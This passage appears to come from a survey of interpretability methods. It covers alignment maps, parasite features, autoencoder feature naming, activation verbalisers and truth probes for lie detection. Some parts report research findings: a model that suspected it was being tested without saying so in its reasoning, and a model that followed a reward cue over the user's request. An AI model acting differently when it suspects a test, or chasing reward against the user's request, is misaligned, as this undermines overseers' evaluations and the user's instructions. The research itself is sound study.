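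If every activation identifies its input, φ can work like a lookup table. It can mark each activation with the value that the algorithm's variable would have for that input. For each swap, it can also turn the altered list back into an activation that leads to the required output. Such a φ gets a perfect score whether or not the network works like the algorithm, so the score is no evidence that the network does.

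The team also tested how easy such maps are to find. They trained small three-layer networks on the task with two pairs of objects, and the networks answered more than 99% of cases correctly. With rotations, the match to the obvious algorithm was much worse in the third layer, and this drop seemed to show where the network keeps its intermediate results. With a nonlinear map, the match was nearly perfect in every layer. The most complex maps reached a match of over 80% even on networks with random weights.

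Another experiment used Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters. Their task was to complete sentences such as "Maria and Tom went to the market. Tom gave a melon to", where the answer is "Maria". The proposed algorithm records in one intermediate variable whether the giver is the first or second person named, then outputs the other name. Only the two largest sizes learned the task, but with a nonlinear map, even untrained models of every size reached an interchange-intervention accuracy of 100%.

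These models don't solve the task, which violates the theorem's fifth assumption, so the experiment covers a case that the proof doesn't. An untrained model can't have learned who receives melons, but its activations still preserve the names and their order. The map can learn to convert those activations into ones that make the model output the required name. So if the match is better than the model's own performance, the map may be doing the task itself.

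None of the maps did much better than 50% for an algorithm that copies the first object before comparing anything, probably because the nonlinear map was too small. The maps for the language models also failed when the training and test sentences had no names in common. An ordinary test set would not have revealed this failure, since the maps did well on new sentences that reused the training names.

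### What a restriction assumes

One solution is to allow only linear maps, which can't work as arbitrary lookup tables. A good match is then harder to get and more informative. But if the network doesn't represent its variables linearly, the search can fail for a variable that the network uses. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* cites small recurrent networks, trained to repeat sequences, that use a vector's direction to store a symbol's identity and the vector's magnitude to store the symbol's position in the sequence. Information about several symbols can then lie along one line, and a linear map can't separate it.

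Sutter, Minder and colleagues call this a dilemma, because nobody has a principled way to decide how complex a map may be. Their results give some support to linear maps. During training, the linear match for the 410-million-parameter model roughly followed the model's accuracy on the task, while the most complex map matched almost perfectly from the start. They were inclined to see this as evidence for linear representations, but said they couldn't justify the intuition formally. The linear match was also sometimes higher than the model's accuracy, so even linear maps may have learned part of the task.

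*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* defends restrictions in a different way. It accepts the theorem, and even that every network implements every algorithm in a minimal sense, because the map does let someone control the output. But it argues that an arbitrary map lacks explanatory value. People usually want an explanation to predict what a system will do on cases they haven't tried, or after more training. If a child compares the two pairs the way the algorithm does, she should manage a version with arrows as soon as she can tell up from down. A map fitted to every detail of the old cases gives no reason to expect her to succeed on the new version.

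On this view, linear maps are useful because later parts of a network can easily read linear information, so the states these maps find are more likely to be ones the network uses. The paper cites a 2025 study by Jing Huang and colleagues, in which variables found with linear maps helped predict models' behavior on changed versions of a task, such as a question about prices in Turkish lira instead of Canadian dollars. The paper also says that, as of 2025, nobody had found a causal variable with a nonlinear representation in a pretrained large language model. But most researchers had looked only for linear ones, which weakens this evidence.

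Testing whether a map generalises is a stronger defence than requiring it to be linear, because the test doesn't assume anything about how the network stores information. A researcher can fit any kind of map on one set of names and test it on another. The nonlinear maps failed this test. If a linear map fails, she should also consider whether she has described the variable badly, as happened with the colours of Othello discs.

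### Illusions with linear maps

A linear map can still connect two things that are unrelated in the network. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with a rule that English doesn't have, in which a sentence about a man takes a singular verb and a sentence about a woman takes a plural one ("the woman next to the counter are"). A language model has one direction that distinguishes male from female subjects and another that makes its next verb singular or plural. With a map that combines the two, swapping the subject's gender can change the verb. The team found such a map for Pythia-1b, even though the model has no reason to follow this rule.

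Nobody would believe in that rule, so the illusion is harmless. The other example is harder to dismiss. When people add 27 and 64, they add 7 and 4, write down 1 and carry 1 to the tens. A benchmark for interpretability methods had listed this "carry" as a variable that language models might use. If a model does, replacing the carry with the one from 18 + 11, which is 0, should change the answer from 91 to 81. In Llama-3.1-8B, rotations couldn't produce this effect, but a rotation followed by a linear map on just two coordinates could.

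A simplified version shows why this isn't good evidence that the model uses the carry. Let d be +1 if the ones digits produce a carry and −1 if they don't, and let s be a position along another direction that raises or lowers the answer. Suppose the network never uses d to set s. The researcher's map rewrites the pair as

u = d and v = s − kd,

where k is a constant. She swaps u and converts back, which gives

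s′ = s_base + k(d_source − d_base).

If both sums have a carry, or neither does, s stays the same and so does the answer. If only the source has a carry, s rises by 2k, and the right k raises the answer by 10. If only the base has a carry, the answer falls by 10. The swaps therefore agree with the carrying algorithm in every case, but the map alone creates the link between d and s. Sutter, Yao and colleagues call the result a parasite feature and prove that an invertible linear map can create one whenever the inputs form tight enough clusters along d and the outputs respond predictably to s.

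The researchers erased the two dimensions they had identified with their map to check whether Llama needed them. The model's accuracy on two-digit sums fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, compared with an average of 99.12% after erasing random pairs of dimensions. When all digits are equally common, 45% of sums need a carry, so a model that relied on these dimensions alone for carrying should have done far worse. The researchers acknowledge that the model may have compensated for the loss, so the erasure is strong evidence but not proof. They also used the same carry information to change answers by amounts other than 10, which no sensible addition algorithm would do.

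This last test works like a control task for interventions. If a method can make a model appear to follow a nonsensical rule, its success with a sensible rule gives that rule little support. Aryaman Arora and colleagues had already used control tasks with causal abstraction in 2024. *Theoretical Linguistics Constrains Hypothesis-Driven Causal Abstraction in Mechanistic Interpretability* proposes taking hypotheses from established rules of grammar and sound. That would exclude the rule about men and women, but a similar appeal to arithmetic wouldn't exclude carrying, because carrying is a valid way to add.

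An older dispute concerns a similar illusion. In 2024, Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues showed that swapping along one direction can combine a part that distinguishes the inputs but doesn't affect the output with a "dormant" part that affects the output but doesn't vary in normal runs. They considered such results unfaithful to the network because the swap uses the network's null space, the directions that later layers ignore. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied that a real representation may lie partly in the null space, so using it doesn't by itself make a finding false. Their reply is reasonable, but it doesn't resolve the problem in the carry example, where neither direction has to be dormant or without effect.

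One useful check is to plot the model's output at each point in the plane that the map found. For ordinary subject-verb agreement, Sutter, Yao and colleagues found that singular subjects lay in the region where the model produces singular verbs, and plural subjects in the region where it produces plural verbs. For the two parasite features, the direction that separated the inputs was perpendicular to the direction that changed the output.

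### Judging by behaviour

A test that uses only a model's outputs doesn't need an alignment map. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. The models' next turns were nearly always legal. A model that had learned the street map should also allow the same continuations after any two routes to the same intersection, and different continuations after routes to different intersections, but these models often failed to do so. The map that the researchers reconstructed from the models' outputs contained streets that don't exist, and the models navigated much worse when forced to take detours.

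A second study, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), by Vafa and different coauthors, tested whether a model that predicts orbits has learned Newton's law of gravity. They trained a transformer on simulated planetary orbits, and it predicted the planets' positions well. Then they trained it further on a few examples to predict the force on a planet. A few examples should be enough for a model that has learned Newton's law. Instead, its predictions implied strange force laws, which changed with the sample of planets used.

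These studies have an important advantage over swaps because they check the model's own answers against a street map and a physical law, so no probe or alignment map can supply the concept. They also show that a high score on ordinary predictions can mean little. But neither study shows that the models lack all internal information about places or forces. A model might represent its position correctly but use it badly on a detour. A model can predict orbits from their shapes and past positions without representing force, so the second study is better evidence about what the model can readily apply than about everything its activations contain.

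Success would also be ambiguous. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg imagine a program that predicts every position in tic-tac-toe from a table of move sequences. It would pass any test of its predictions, but they don't think it helpful to say that it has a model of the game. Such a table would be impossibly big for larger games and for cities, so success on a wide range of new cases makes this explanation less plausible, but it doesn't show which of the remaining mechanisms the network uses.

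### Stating the requirements in advance

If every method can mislead, a researcher could at least decide beforehand what a system must do to count as having a concept. Lovering and Pavlick (2022) tried this in *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks*. They borrowed the unit test from software engineering, where it checks that one part of a program meets a written requirement, and took their requirements from the philosopher Jerry Fodor's theory of concepts.

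Their systems learned 18 invented words for simple images. Each word stood for a combination of layout (horizontal, vertical or ring), shape (rectangle, oval or polygon) and outline (clean or fuzzy). "Dax", for instance, might mean a particular layout, shape and outline together. There were five image networks, three of them pretrained, and four tests:

- Grounding: changing the relevant part of an image changes the word as it should.
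- Reuse: a single way of reading "horizontal" works for every word that includes it, including words not used to fit the reading.
- Modularity: erasing one concept, such as "horizontal", leaves the others readable.
- Causality: after someone erases a concept, the system can only guess at words that depend on it, and does as well as before on the rest.

The networks passed the tests of grounding, reuse and modularity but failed the test of causality. Lovering and Pavlick could read the parts of each word from the activations and remove them separately, but the networks' choice of words didn't depend on those parts in the required way. The first three tests alone would have suggested that the networks had learned the concepts.

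The failure may be due more to the erasing method than to the networks. In most of the experiments, Lovering and Pavlick erased only the most prominent direction for each concept, and their method could remove only linear information. They also looked mainly at the networks' final activations. They point out that their tests apply to the whole system, including the tools that read and erase concepts, so the same network could pass with better tools, which they thought might be enough to close the gap.

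Distributed alignment search is one such tool. It has researchers predict the exact result of each swap, instead of only requiring that erasing the concept do damage. The benchmark that proposed the carry variable also gives researchers a named algorithm to test before they look inside the model. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg offer their definitions as a checklist for experiments, and ask whether the proposed internal model is enough to determine what the network does. In their example of a robot vacuum cleaner, the robot's state on a simplified floor plan must be enough to determine its movements. The carry example shows why such a checklist also needs a test that an invented connection would fail, such as running the same search with a rule the network can't plausibly follow.

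## Naming features found without labels

Every test so far has started with a concept that a person chose, such as the owner of a disc or the carry in a sum. A sparse autoencoder is trained only on the model's activations, so it can't learn a list of capitals from labels as a probe can. If one of its features is active on Paris, Nairobi and Canberra and almost nowhere else, that looks like good evidence that the model itself groups these cities together.

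In a common design, the autoencoder turns an activation h into a list of feature strengths f, then turns f back into an approximation ĥ:

f = TopK(W₁h + b₁), ĥ = W₂f + b₂.

TopK keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero. Training adjusts the weights to make ĥ as close to h as possible. With k = 32, the autoencoder rebuilds each activation from 32 of its tens of thousands of features. Each feature has an encoder direction, which determines when it is active, and a decoder direction, which it adds to ĥ.

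This produces a numbered list of unnamed features. When someone decides that feature 20,417 means "capital city", they reintroduce human concepts and the risk of circularity.

### How a language model names a feature

An autoencoder can have more than 100,000 features, too many for people to name by hand. Researchers usually rely on variants of a procedure that Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. They applied it to single neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older language model, but it works the same way for autoencoder features. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, describe the steps:

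1. Run 50,000 text excerpts through the network and keep the 20 that activate the neuron most.
2. Show these to a larger model, GPT-4, and ask for a short description of what activates the neuron.
3. Give GPT-4 only the description and some test excerpts, and ask it to predict the neuron's activation on each word.
4. Compare the predictions s with the true activations a.

The score is the correlation

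ρ = cov(s, a) / (σₛσₐ),

where cov is the covariance and σ the standard deviation. A score of 1 means that the predictions rise and fall exactly in proportion to the activations, and 0 means that they have no linear relation. Because most neurons are rarely active, the test combines excerpts that activate the neuron strongly with random ones.

OpenAI reports that descriptions of over 1,000 of the model's 307,200 neurons scored at least 0.8, but that the vast majority scored poorly. A stricter score replaces the neuron's activations with the predicted ones while the model runs and measures how much the output changes. This takes a lot of compute, so Bills and colleagues at OpenAI mostly used the correlation, which they found to be a reasonable substitute.

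### A high score for an incomplete description

In this invented example, a feature is active on 1,000 words of a million-word text, and GPT-4 has described it as "capital cities".

| Words | Number | True activation | Predicted activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names of capitals | 200 | 8 | 10 |
| "Embassy", "ministry" and similar words | 800 | 2 | 0 |
| All other words | 999,000 | 0 | 0 |

The strongest examples are all capitals, so the description fits them all. The description misses 800 of the 1,000 active words, yet the correlation over the whole text is about 0.89, because an activation of 8 affects a correlation much more than an activation of 2. A small test is even less likely to expose the problem, because five random excerpts of 20 words each have about a 90% chance of containing no active word.

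*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) proposed two measures that would detect this. Precision is the share of cases fitting the description that activate the neuron. Recall is the share of cases activating the neuron that fit the description. In the example, precision is 1 but recall is 0.20.

They tested 300 of the GPT-2 neurons whose descriptions had scored at least 0.8. Average precision was 0.64 and average recall was 0.50. Their example shows how a description can score high but have low precision. Suppose a neuron is active only on "2000", but its description is "the years 2000 and 2001". Precision is 0.5 on a test that uses both years equally. But if one excerpt in a thousand contains "2001", five random excerpts used for scoring have only a 0.5% chance of including it.

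These measures count any activation above zero, however weak. If the network ignores weak activations, the recall of 0.50 understates how well the descriptions fit. But the same rule raises the precision of 0.64, because even a trace of activity counts as a success. Huang and colleagues also swapped neurons' values between prompts, as in the interchange interventions of the previous section, and found no evidence that the neurons played the roles their descriptions suggested.

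Testing a feature's description on new text helps only if the text covers the feature's full range. The text should include passages that activate the feature weakly as well as strongly, and passages that fit the description but that the researcher chose without checking whether they activate the feature.

### When the writer and the scorer share a mistake

The writer and the scorer can't get a high score just by agreeing with each other, because the predictions have to match measured activations. But they can misread a description in the same way. Suppose a feature tracks how famous a city is, not whether it is a capital. Among 100 test cities, it is active on 40 famous capitals and 10 famous non-capitals, and inactive on 50 obscure non-capitals. The writer calls it "capital cities". If the scorer also mistakes the ten famous non-capitals for capitals, it predicts every activation correctly,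 and precision and recall are both 1. If the scorer used an official list of capitals, it would miss those ten activations, and recall would be 0.80.

The model under study has learned from similar text as well. It may group Sydney with the capitals because people often write about them in similar ways. The writer may call that group "capitals" for the same reason, and the scorer may apply the name just as loosely, without anyone checking a list of capitals. A current model probably wouldn't get Sydney wrong, but a description such as "formal language" leaves much more room for all three to make the same mistake. The writer also has to use words it has learned, and OpenAI acknowledges that neurons might represent concepts that people have no words for.

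The check is more circular when the score also helps choose the feature. Bills and colleagues started with a random direction, wrote a description of it, adjusted the direction to raise the description's score, and repeated the process. In one layer, the resulting directions scored 0.718 on average, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons. The procedure fitted each direction to GPT-4's predictions, so a fair test would need new text and preferably a different scorer.

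People can provide an outside check. Bills and colleagues confirmed that people preferred higher-scoring descriptions, which makes it less likely that GPT-4 was passing itself information in a form that people couldn't understand. Huang and colleagues used another language model to write their test sentences, then checked the sentences by hand and found that more than 95% were valid.

Human checks are expensive, though. *Beyond Top Activations* (2026) budgeted about $2.20 per neuron-description pair for crowdsourced ratings, which covered three raters and 180 inputs. The expected error in the correlation was still around 25%. Combining the ratings with prior estimates from SigLIP, a model that matches images with text, reduced the error to around 20%, but the check then relies partly on a model again. EleutherAI, a research group, estimated that a language model could describe and score 1.5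 million GPT-2 features for $1,300. Human ratings for that many features, at $2.20 each, would cost about $3.3 million.

In practice, people can check only a sample of the features, and it should be drawn at random, not just from those with the best scores. An official list is still a better standard where one exists.

### Similar scores from untrained networks

An accurate description of a feature may still not reflect anything the network learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained autoencoders on the activations of Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, using both the normal models and several versions with random weights. As a control, they also gave a trained model random noise in place of each word's usual vector, so that the same word had a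 different vector each time it appeared.

In one study, researchers sampled 100 features from each autoencoder and used one language model, Llama 3.1 70B, both to write the descriptions and to score them. For the scoring, the model was given a text with some words marked and had to decide from the description whether those were the words that activate the feature. In the largest Pythia model, the AUROCs for trained and random networks overlapped across the layers, while those for the noise control stayed near 0.5. So a high average score is very weak evidence that a network has learned the concepts in its features' descriptions.

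The descriptions of the random networks' features may have been accurate. A random network still gives the word "Nairobi" a fairly consistent activation pattern, so an autoencoder can find a feature for that word. The description "the word Nairobi" is then accurate and predicts new activations very well.

To distinguish such features from more abstract ones, Heap and colleagues used entropy to measure how widely each feature's activation was spread over different words. Entropy is 0 bits for a feature active only on "Nairobi", and 3 bits for one equally active on the names of eight capitals. It rose in later layers of the trained models, but in the random models it tended to be lower and didn't rise in this way. Entropy doesn't directly measure abstraction, since a feature equally active on eight unrelated words also gets 3 bits, and the noise control had high entropy throughout.

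Other studies had found clearer differences. In 2023, Trenton Bricken and colleagues reported that description scores separated trained from random networks well when the networks had only one layer. In 2024, Adam Karvonen and colleagues found that autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues also found a larger gap in their smallest models, and they argue that chess differs from language because useful chess concepts, such as a fork, aren't necessarily rare. They object to using the average score as proof, but they don't claim that autoencoders find nothing more in trained networks.

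The scores measure whether a description predicts a feature's activity, but not whether training created the feature. Testing that requires the same comparison with untrained networks that probes need. For "capital city", the researcher would look for a feature in the trained network that is active on many capitals, then check that no feature in the untrained network performs equally well.

### Two autoencoders, two lists of features

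If autoencoders simply uncovered a network's own concepts, two of them trained on the same activations should find the same features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. They then matched features one-to-one across each pair to make the total similarity as high as possible. They counted two features as shared if the encoder and decoder directions gave the same match, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 for both.

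Autoencoders trained on Pythia-160M, with about 32,000 features each, shared only 42% of their features. Those trained on Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 features each, shared 30%. Among nine autoencoders trained on Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical one had no match in any of the other eight.

Unmatched features tended to have less accurate descriptions, but some of their descriptions scored very well. The description of one feature, which was active on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, scored 0.865. The nearest available match in the other autoencoder had a similarity of only 0.10, and its description was about characters inside longer words. A good description therefore doesn't guarantee that a second autoencoder would find the same feature.

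The amount of training data matters too. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared autoencoders trained on less data with one trained on 500 million activations. For one design on Gemma-2-2B, 2% of features had a close match after 5 million activations and 29% after 50 million. Description scores didn't rise steadily with more data, and in several settings they fell. Training on unusually varied activations instead of a random sample raised description scores in 79% of comparisons but made the reconstructions less faithful. A researcher who picks the autoencoder with the best descriptions may therefore pick one that represents the network less well.

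But these results don't mean the features are arbitrary. Earlier work found more than 90% overlap for smaller autoencoders of a different design. Ghosh and colleagues also cite Lan and colleagues, who found that different autoencoders' features span similar spaces, and Gerasimov and colleagues, who found that the unstable features carry little information for reconstruction and cluster in small subspaces that do recur. On this view, two autoencoders can divide the same space along different axes, much as two maps can show the same town with differently angled grids.

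This is a good defence of the space but not of the feature names. One autoencoder might have a "capital city" feature, while another has separate features for African and European capitals and none for capitals in general. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an autoencoder offers a useful way to divide up the activations, not a complete list of the features a model uses. Anyone who claims that a model has a "capital city" feature should therefore report how many of several independently trained autoencoders contain a close match.

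### Putting activations into words

Some newer methods skip the list of features and ask a language model to describe an activation directly. This model, the verbaliser, is often a copy of the target, the model being studied. Researchers insert the target's activation into the verbaliser as it runs and ask a question about it, such as which country the text is about. One method, Patchscopes, can do this without extra training if the two models are the same. Another, latent interpretation tuning (LIT), trains the verbaliser to answer questions about inserted activations.

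In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tested whether a verbaliser's answers depend on anything inside the target model. The benchmark questions were about simple facts, such as the currency of a country mentioned in the text. As a control, they gave the verbaliser's base model the original text and the question, but not the activations.

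| Model | LIT | Patchscopes | Text only, no activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.64 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.61 | 0.27 | 0.68 |

These are average accuracies over six kinds of fact. Using the text alone worked at least as well as either method, so a high score on this benchmark gives no reason to think a verbaliser reports the target's knowledge. The verbaliser may recover the text from the activation and answer from its own knowledge. In another experiment, the researchers trained a separate model to reconstruct the text from all the activations at one layer. A model given only this reconstruction identified the currency 82% of the time, compared with 79% for LIT.

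Next, they trained the target on biographies of invented people with invented attributes, to give it knowledge that the verbaliser lacked, and confirmed that it had learned them. Both methods then scored 0.00 on all six attributes, such as country and favourite food. In another version, they used real attributes but shuffled them among the people, so that names no longer hinted at countries or foods. The verbaliser's answers matched the original attributes better than the shuffled ones that the target had learned.

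They also did the reverse, teaching invented facts to the verbaliser but not to the target. A faithful description of the target's knowledge should have scored 0%, but accuracy ranged from 12% to 50%. Lucky guesses could explain some of this, because each attribute had at most ten possible values and Patchscopes got a separate attempt for each layer. The verbalisers may also not be the only cause of the failures with invented people. In a related experiment, a linear probe trained directly on the target's activations was only 18% to 38% accurate, so these facts were hard to read even without a verbaliser.

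More recent systems train the verbaliser more extensively. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained models to answer a wide range of questions about activations. They report that the models match or beat the best existing methods on auditing benchmarks, including in settings unlike their training. But this kind of training needs questions with known answers, which usually come from the source text, so it can reward a verbaliser for recovering the text.

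In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) avoid such questions in their main training stage. One copy of the target model turns an activation into a written description, and a second copy, cut off at the layer under study, turns the description back into an activation. Training minimises the squared difference between the original and reconstructed activations. For the Claude models they studied, the reconstructions accounted for 60% to 80% of the variation in activations.

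This method introduces human concepts before the main training begins. Without preparation, the describing copy produced nonsense, so the researchers first trained both copies on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the source text. This initial training alone brought the reconstructions to 30% to 40%, and the later descriptions kept the summaries' style.

Accurate reconstruction doesn't require the description to cover anything beyond the input. The second copy initially has the same early layers that produced the activation, so if a description repeated the source text, those layers could recompute much of the activation. The researchers acknowledge that a language model given the full text would probably do well on their five quantitative tests, which they use only to compare stages of training.

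Rewording the descriptions, shuffling their points or translating them into French made the reconstructions only slightly worse, which ruled out the possibility that the two copies had developed a private code. However, the descriptions often contained false details about the source text. Broad themes were more reliable than specific claims, and claims that recurred at several nearby words were more likely to be true.

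The best evidence that the descriptions go beyond the text comes from checks outside the autoencoder. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in other languages. In one case, the descriptions mentioned Russian well before the reply began, and even before the word "vodka", the prompt's only obvious hint. The researchers then found faulty training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the replies in the original language. In five such cases, the descriptions repeatedly mentioned the language of the coming reply and almost never mentioned other foreign languages.

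Interventions give further support. In one test, the system prompt said even numbers earned a reward, and the model usually gave an even number when the user asked for an odd one. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description, turned both versions into activations, and added the difference to the model's activation at one point in the prompt. This made odd answers more common and had a larger effect than a random change.

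The method's use for evaluation awareness is harder to assess. Descriptions of Opus 4.6's activations often suggested that the model suspected a test when its written reasoning didn't mention one. But the copy that writes the descriptions might recover the text and notice for itself that the scenario looks artificial. Making the scenarios more realistic reduced mentions of testing, as expected under either explanation. The researchers also steered the model's activations to change its suspicion of a test, and the descriptions changed as predicted. This is better evidence because it doesn't depend on rewriting the scenario, but Noël found that directions for evaluation awareness can also carry other differences between prompts.

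The control from Li and colleagues would help here. A researcher could give a copy of the describing model only the text and ask whether the scenario looks like a test. She would then count only what the activation adds to that answer. For factual knowledge, she would also have to teach the target something new after making the copies, since both copies start with all of the target's knowledge.

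## Telling what a model believes from what is true

The verbalisers in the previous section could name a country's currency without revealing whether the target model knew it. Probes for truth have a similar problem. Their labels record which statements are true, but lie detection depends on which statements the model believes, and these differ whenever the model is mistaken.

Suppose a model is wrong about 60 of 1,000 test statements. A probe that reads the model's beliefs perfectly agrees with the truth labels on the other 940, so it scores 94%. A probe that scores 97% disagrees with only 30 labels, so it must misread the model's belief on at least 30 of the 60 statements. A researcher who chooses between these probes by accuracy will pick the one that misreads the model's beliefs.

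A lie detector built on that probe would also confuse mistakes with lies. If the model believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia and says so, the probe marks the statement as false, and the detector reports a lie.

### What would count as a belief

Belief is a propositional attitude, the philosophical term for a stance towards something that can be true or false. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that knowing which concepts are active in a model isn't enough to understand it. If "kill" and "humans" are both active, the model might be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Knowing the whole proposition isn't enough either, because a model could believe that a war has started, have that as a goal, or suppose it for the sake of argument.

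Chalmers proposes a long-term project called thought logging, which would list a system's attitudes as they change. An entry might record that the model aims to win a chess game and is 80% confident that a certain queen move will win it. Truth probes could supply only some of these entries, because they are designed to detect something like belief. It isn't obvious how to extend them to goals without independent information about the model's goals.

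Whether language models have beliefs is controversial. Chalmers avoids this dispute by using a broader notion of attitude that doesn't require a mind. In this sense, even a thermostat represents the temperature as 60 degrees and aims for 70. Similarly, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) ask in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* what would make an internal state "belief-like". They look for a mechanism that marks a sentence as true or false, or as more or less likely, and helps determine the model's output. They leave open whether any language model has one.

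Researchers can use payments to measure what a person believes. For example, someone who announces a probability x for an event might receive 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if it happens and 1 − x² dollars if it doesn't. Her expected payment is highest when x is the probability she believes, so she does best by being honest. A language model can't receive the money and may not care about it. But researchers can inspect and change its activations, which they can't do nearly as well with a person, so Herrmann and Levinstein suggest looking for beliefs inside the model. They propose four requirements for what researchers find there, each a matter of degree: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use.

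### Accuracy

Accuracy requires the reading to be mostly right about statements on which the model should have true beliefs, because beliefs are supposed to help explain why the model performs so well. If a state represented truth badly and its errors did not affect performance, calling it a belief would not help explain that performance.

Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring reasonable beliefs instead of true ones. A model trained on misleading text could have false beliefs that fit its evidence, and it seems odd to say that these aren't beliefs. They rejected the idea as too hard to test, because it's difficult to say which falsehoods a model ought to believe after reading most of the high-quality text on the internet.

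Testing a probe's accuracy requires statements whose truth people have already settled. That excludes "Humans have free will" and "Keynesian economics is broadly correct", although a model's view of them would be interesting. Among the statements that remain, the true ones also tend to be easily verified online, believed by most Westerners and accepted by scientists, so a probe can score well by tracking any of these properties instead of truth.

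This is a nuisance problem like the one with fame and capital cities, but harder to fix. A researcher can find truths that most people get wrong, such as that Reno is west of San Diego, and newly measured facts not yet online. But she can't find a truth that no expert accepts, because nobody could have labelled it true.

The best-known failure had a simpler cause, which was negation. In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes to tell true statements, such as "Paris is the capital of France", from false ones, such as "Penguins can fly", and reported high accuracy. Herrmann and Levinstein noticed that the datasets contained no negations, such as "Paris is not the capital of France". When they negated a set of common facts, accuracy on it fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, depending on the layer and the training method. Accuracy fell even for probes that had some training on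 other negated sentences.

Guessing would give about 50%, so these probes weren't detecting beliefs about what the sentences meant. They may have relied partly on word associations, since "Paris", "capital" and "France" go together with or without the "not". The models may still have had beliefs, but high accuracy on the original statements didn't mean the probes had found them.

### Coherence

Coherence requires the reading to roughly follow the rules of logic and probability. If the model strongly believes that Paris is in France, the reading should show strong disbelief that Paris isn't in France. It should give the same result for "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup". It should also work on combined statements, such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author". Without coherence, researchers would have several conflicting readings and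 no way to tell which was the model's view.

An advantage of coherence is that testing it doesn't require truth labels. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even or odd, but a coherent reading shouldn't say that it is both. In 2022, Collin Burns and colleagues used this idea to train a probe without telling it which statements were true. Their method, contrast-consistent search, gives the probe the activations for a statement and its negation. If the probe assigns them probabilities p₊ and p₋, training minimises

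[p₊ − (1 − p₋)]² + [min(p₊, p₋)]².

The first term is zero when the probabilities add up to 1. The second discourages the probe from giving both statements a probability of 0.5. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.01, compared with 0.25 for 0.5 and 0.5.

This doesn't fully avoid circularity, even though no human facts enter the training. Many properties other than truth also reverse when a statement is negated. A probe that gives 1 to whatever most Westerners believe, and 0 to its negation, has a loss of zero. So does a probe for what is true in some fictional world. Probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9 also have the same loss as 0.9 and 0.1, so someone has to decide which end of the scale means "true", normally by checking the probe against known facts.

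Herrmann and Levinstein make this objection to relying on coherence alone, and Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues made a similar one in 2023. Burns's method also gave unreliable readings in practice when sentences were rephrased with negations. Testing more varied sentences would help, but Herrmann and Levinstein expect that many structures besides belief would still pass the coherence test.

### Uniformity

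Uniformity requires one method of reading a model's beliefs to work across subjects. A direction found with statements about cities should also work for plants, numbers and job applicants. This requirement is mainly practical, because researchers can't train a new probe on correct answers for every subject. The point is to learn what a model believes even where nobody knows the answer.

There is some evidence against a single truth direction. In 2023, Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found that the direction could differ even between positive and negative statements about cities. They also found that probes worked better in later layers for statements with more complicated logical structure. Herrmann and Levinstein don't think this rules out uniformity, because a rule for which layer to read for each kind of statement could itself be uniform.

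Uniformity across topics wouldn't be enough on its own, because a direction for "sounds like an encyclopaedia" might work equally well for cities, plants and numbers while still representing style.

### Use

Use requires the model to rely on the state as it would rely on a belief. To test this, Marks and Tegmark asked a model whether statements were true or false while shifting its activations from the "true" side of their direction to the "false" side, or the reverse. If such shifts regularly make the model's judgements worse, that is evidence that it was using the direction.

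A more demanding test would check what follows from the belief. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine asking a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out into the rain. If someone shifts the model's activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity, the model might recommend the newspaper.

When a researcher changes "people" from plural to singular inside a model, the next verb should change from "are" to "is". The effect of changing a belief is harder to predict because it depends on the model's goals. True beliefs help both a model that aims to inform people and one that aims to deceive them, but the two would say very different things.

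An effect on the output also doesn't guarantee that a state meets the other requirements. Chalmers discusses a 2022 method by Kevin Meng and colleagues that edits a language model so that it places the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edited model advises people to fly to Rome to see the tower, so the edited state passes a test of use and looks like a change of belief. But the model doesn't continue the prompt "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower", so the state fails a simple test of coherence.

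### Charity

The accuracy requirement seems to assume part of the answer, because a reading satisfies it only by making the model's beliefs mostly true. In the 1970s, Donald Davidson defended a similar assumption about people. He asked how someone could interpret a speaker whose language and beliefs are both unknown, which he called radical interpretation. If the speaker says something whenever it rains, an interpreter might guess that it means "it's raining", but only by assuming that the speaker usually notices the rain. Davidson argued that nobody could start interpreting a speaker without assuming that she is right about most things, an assumption known as the principle of charity.

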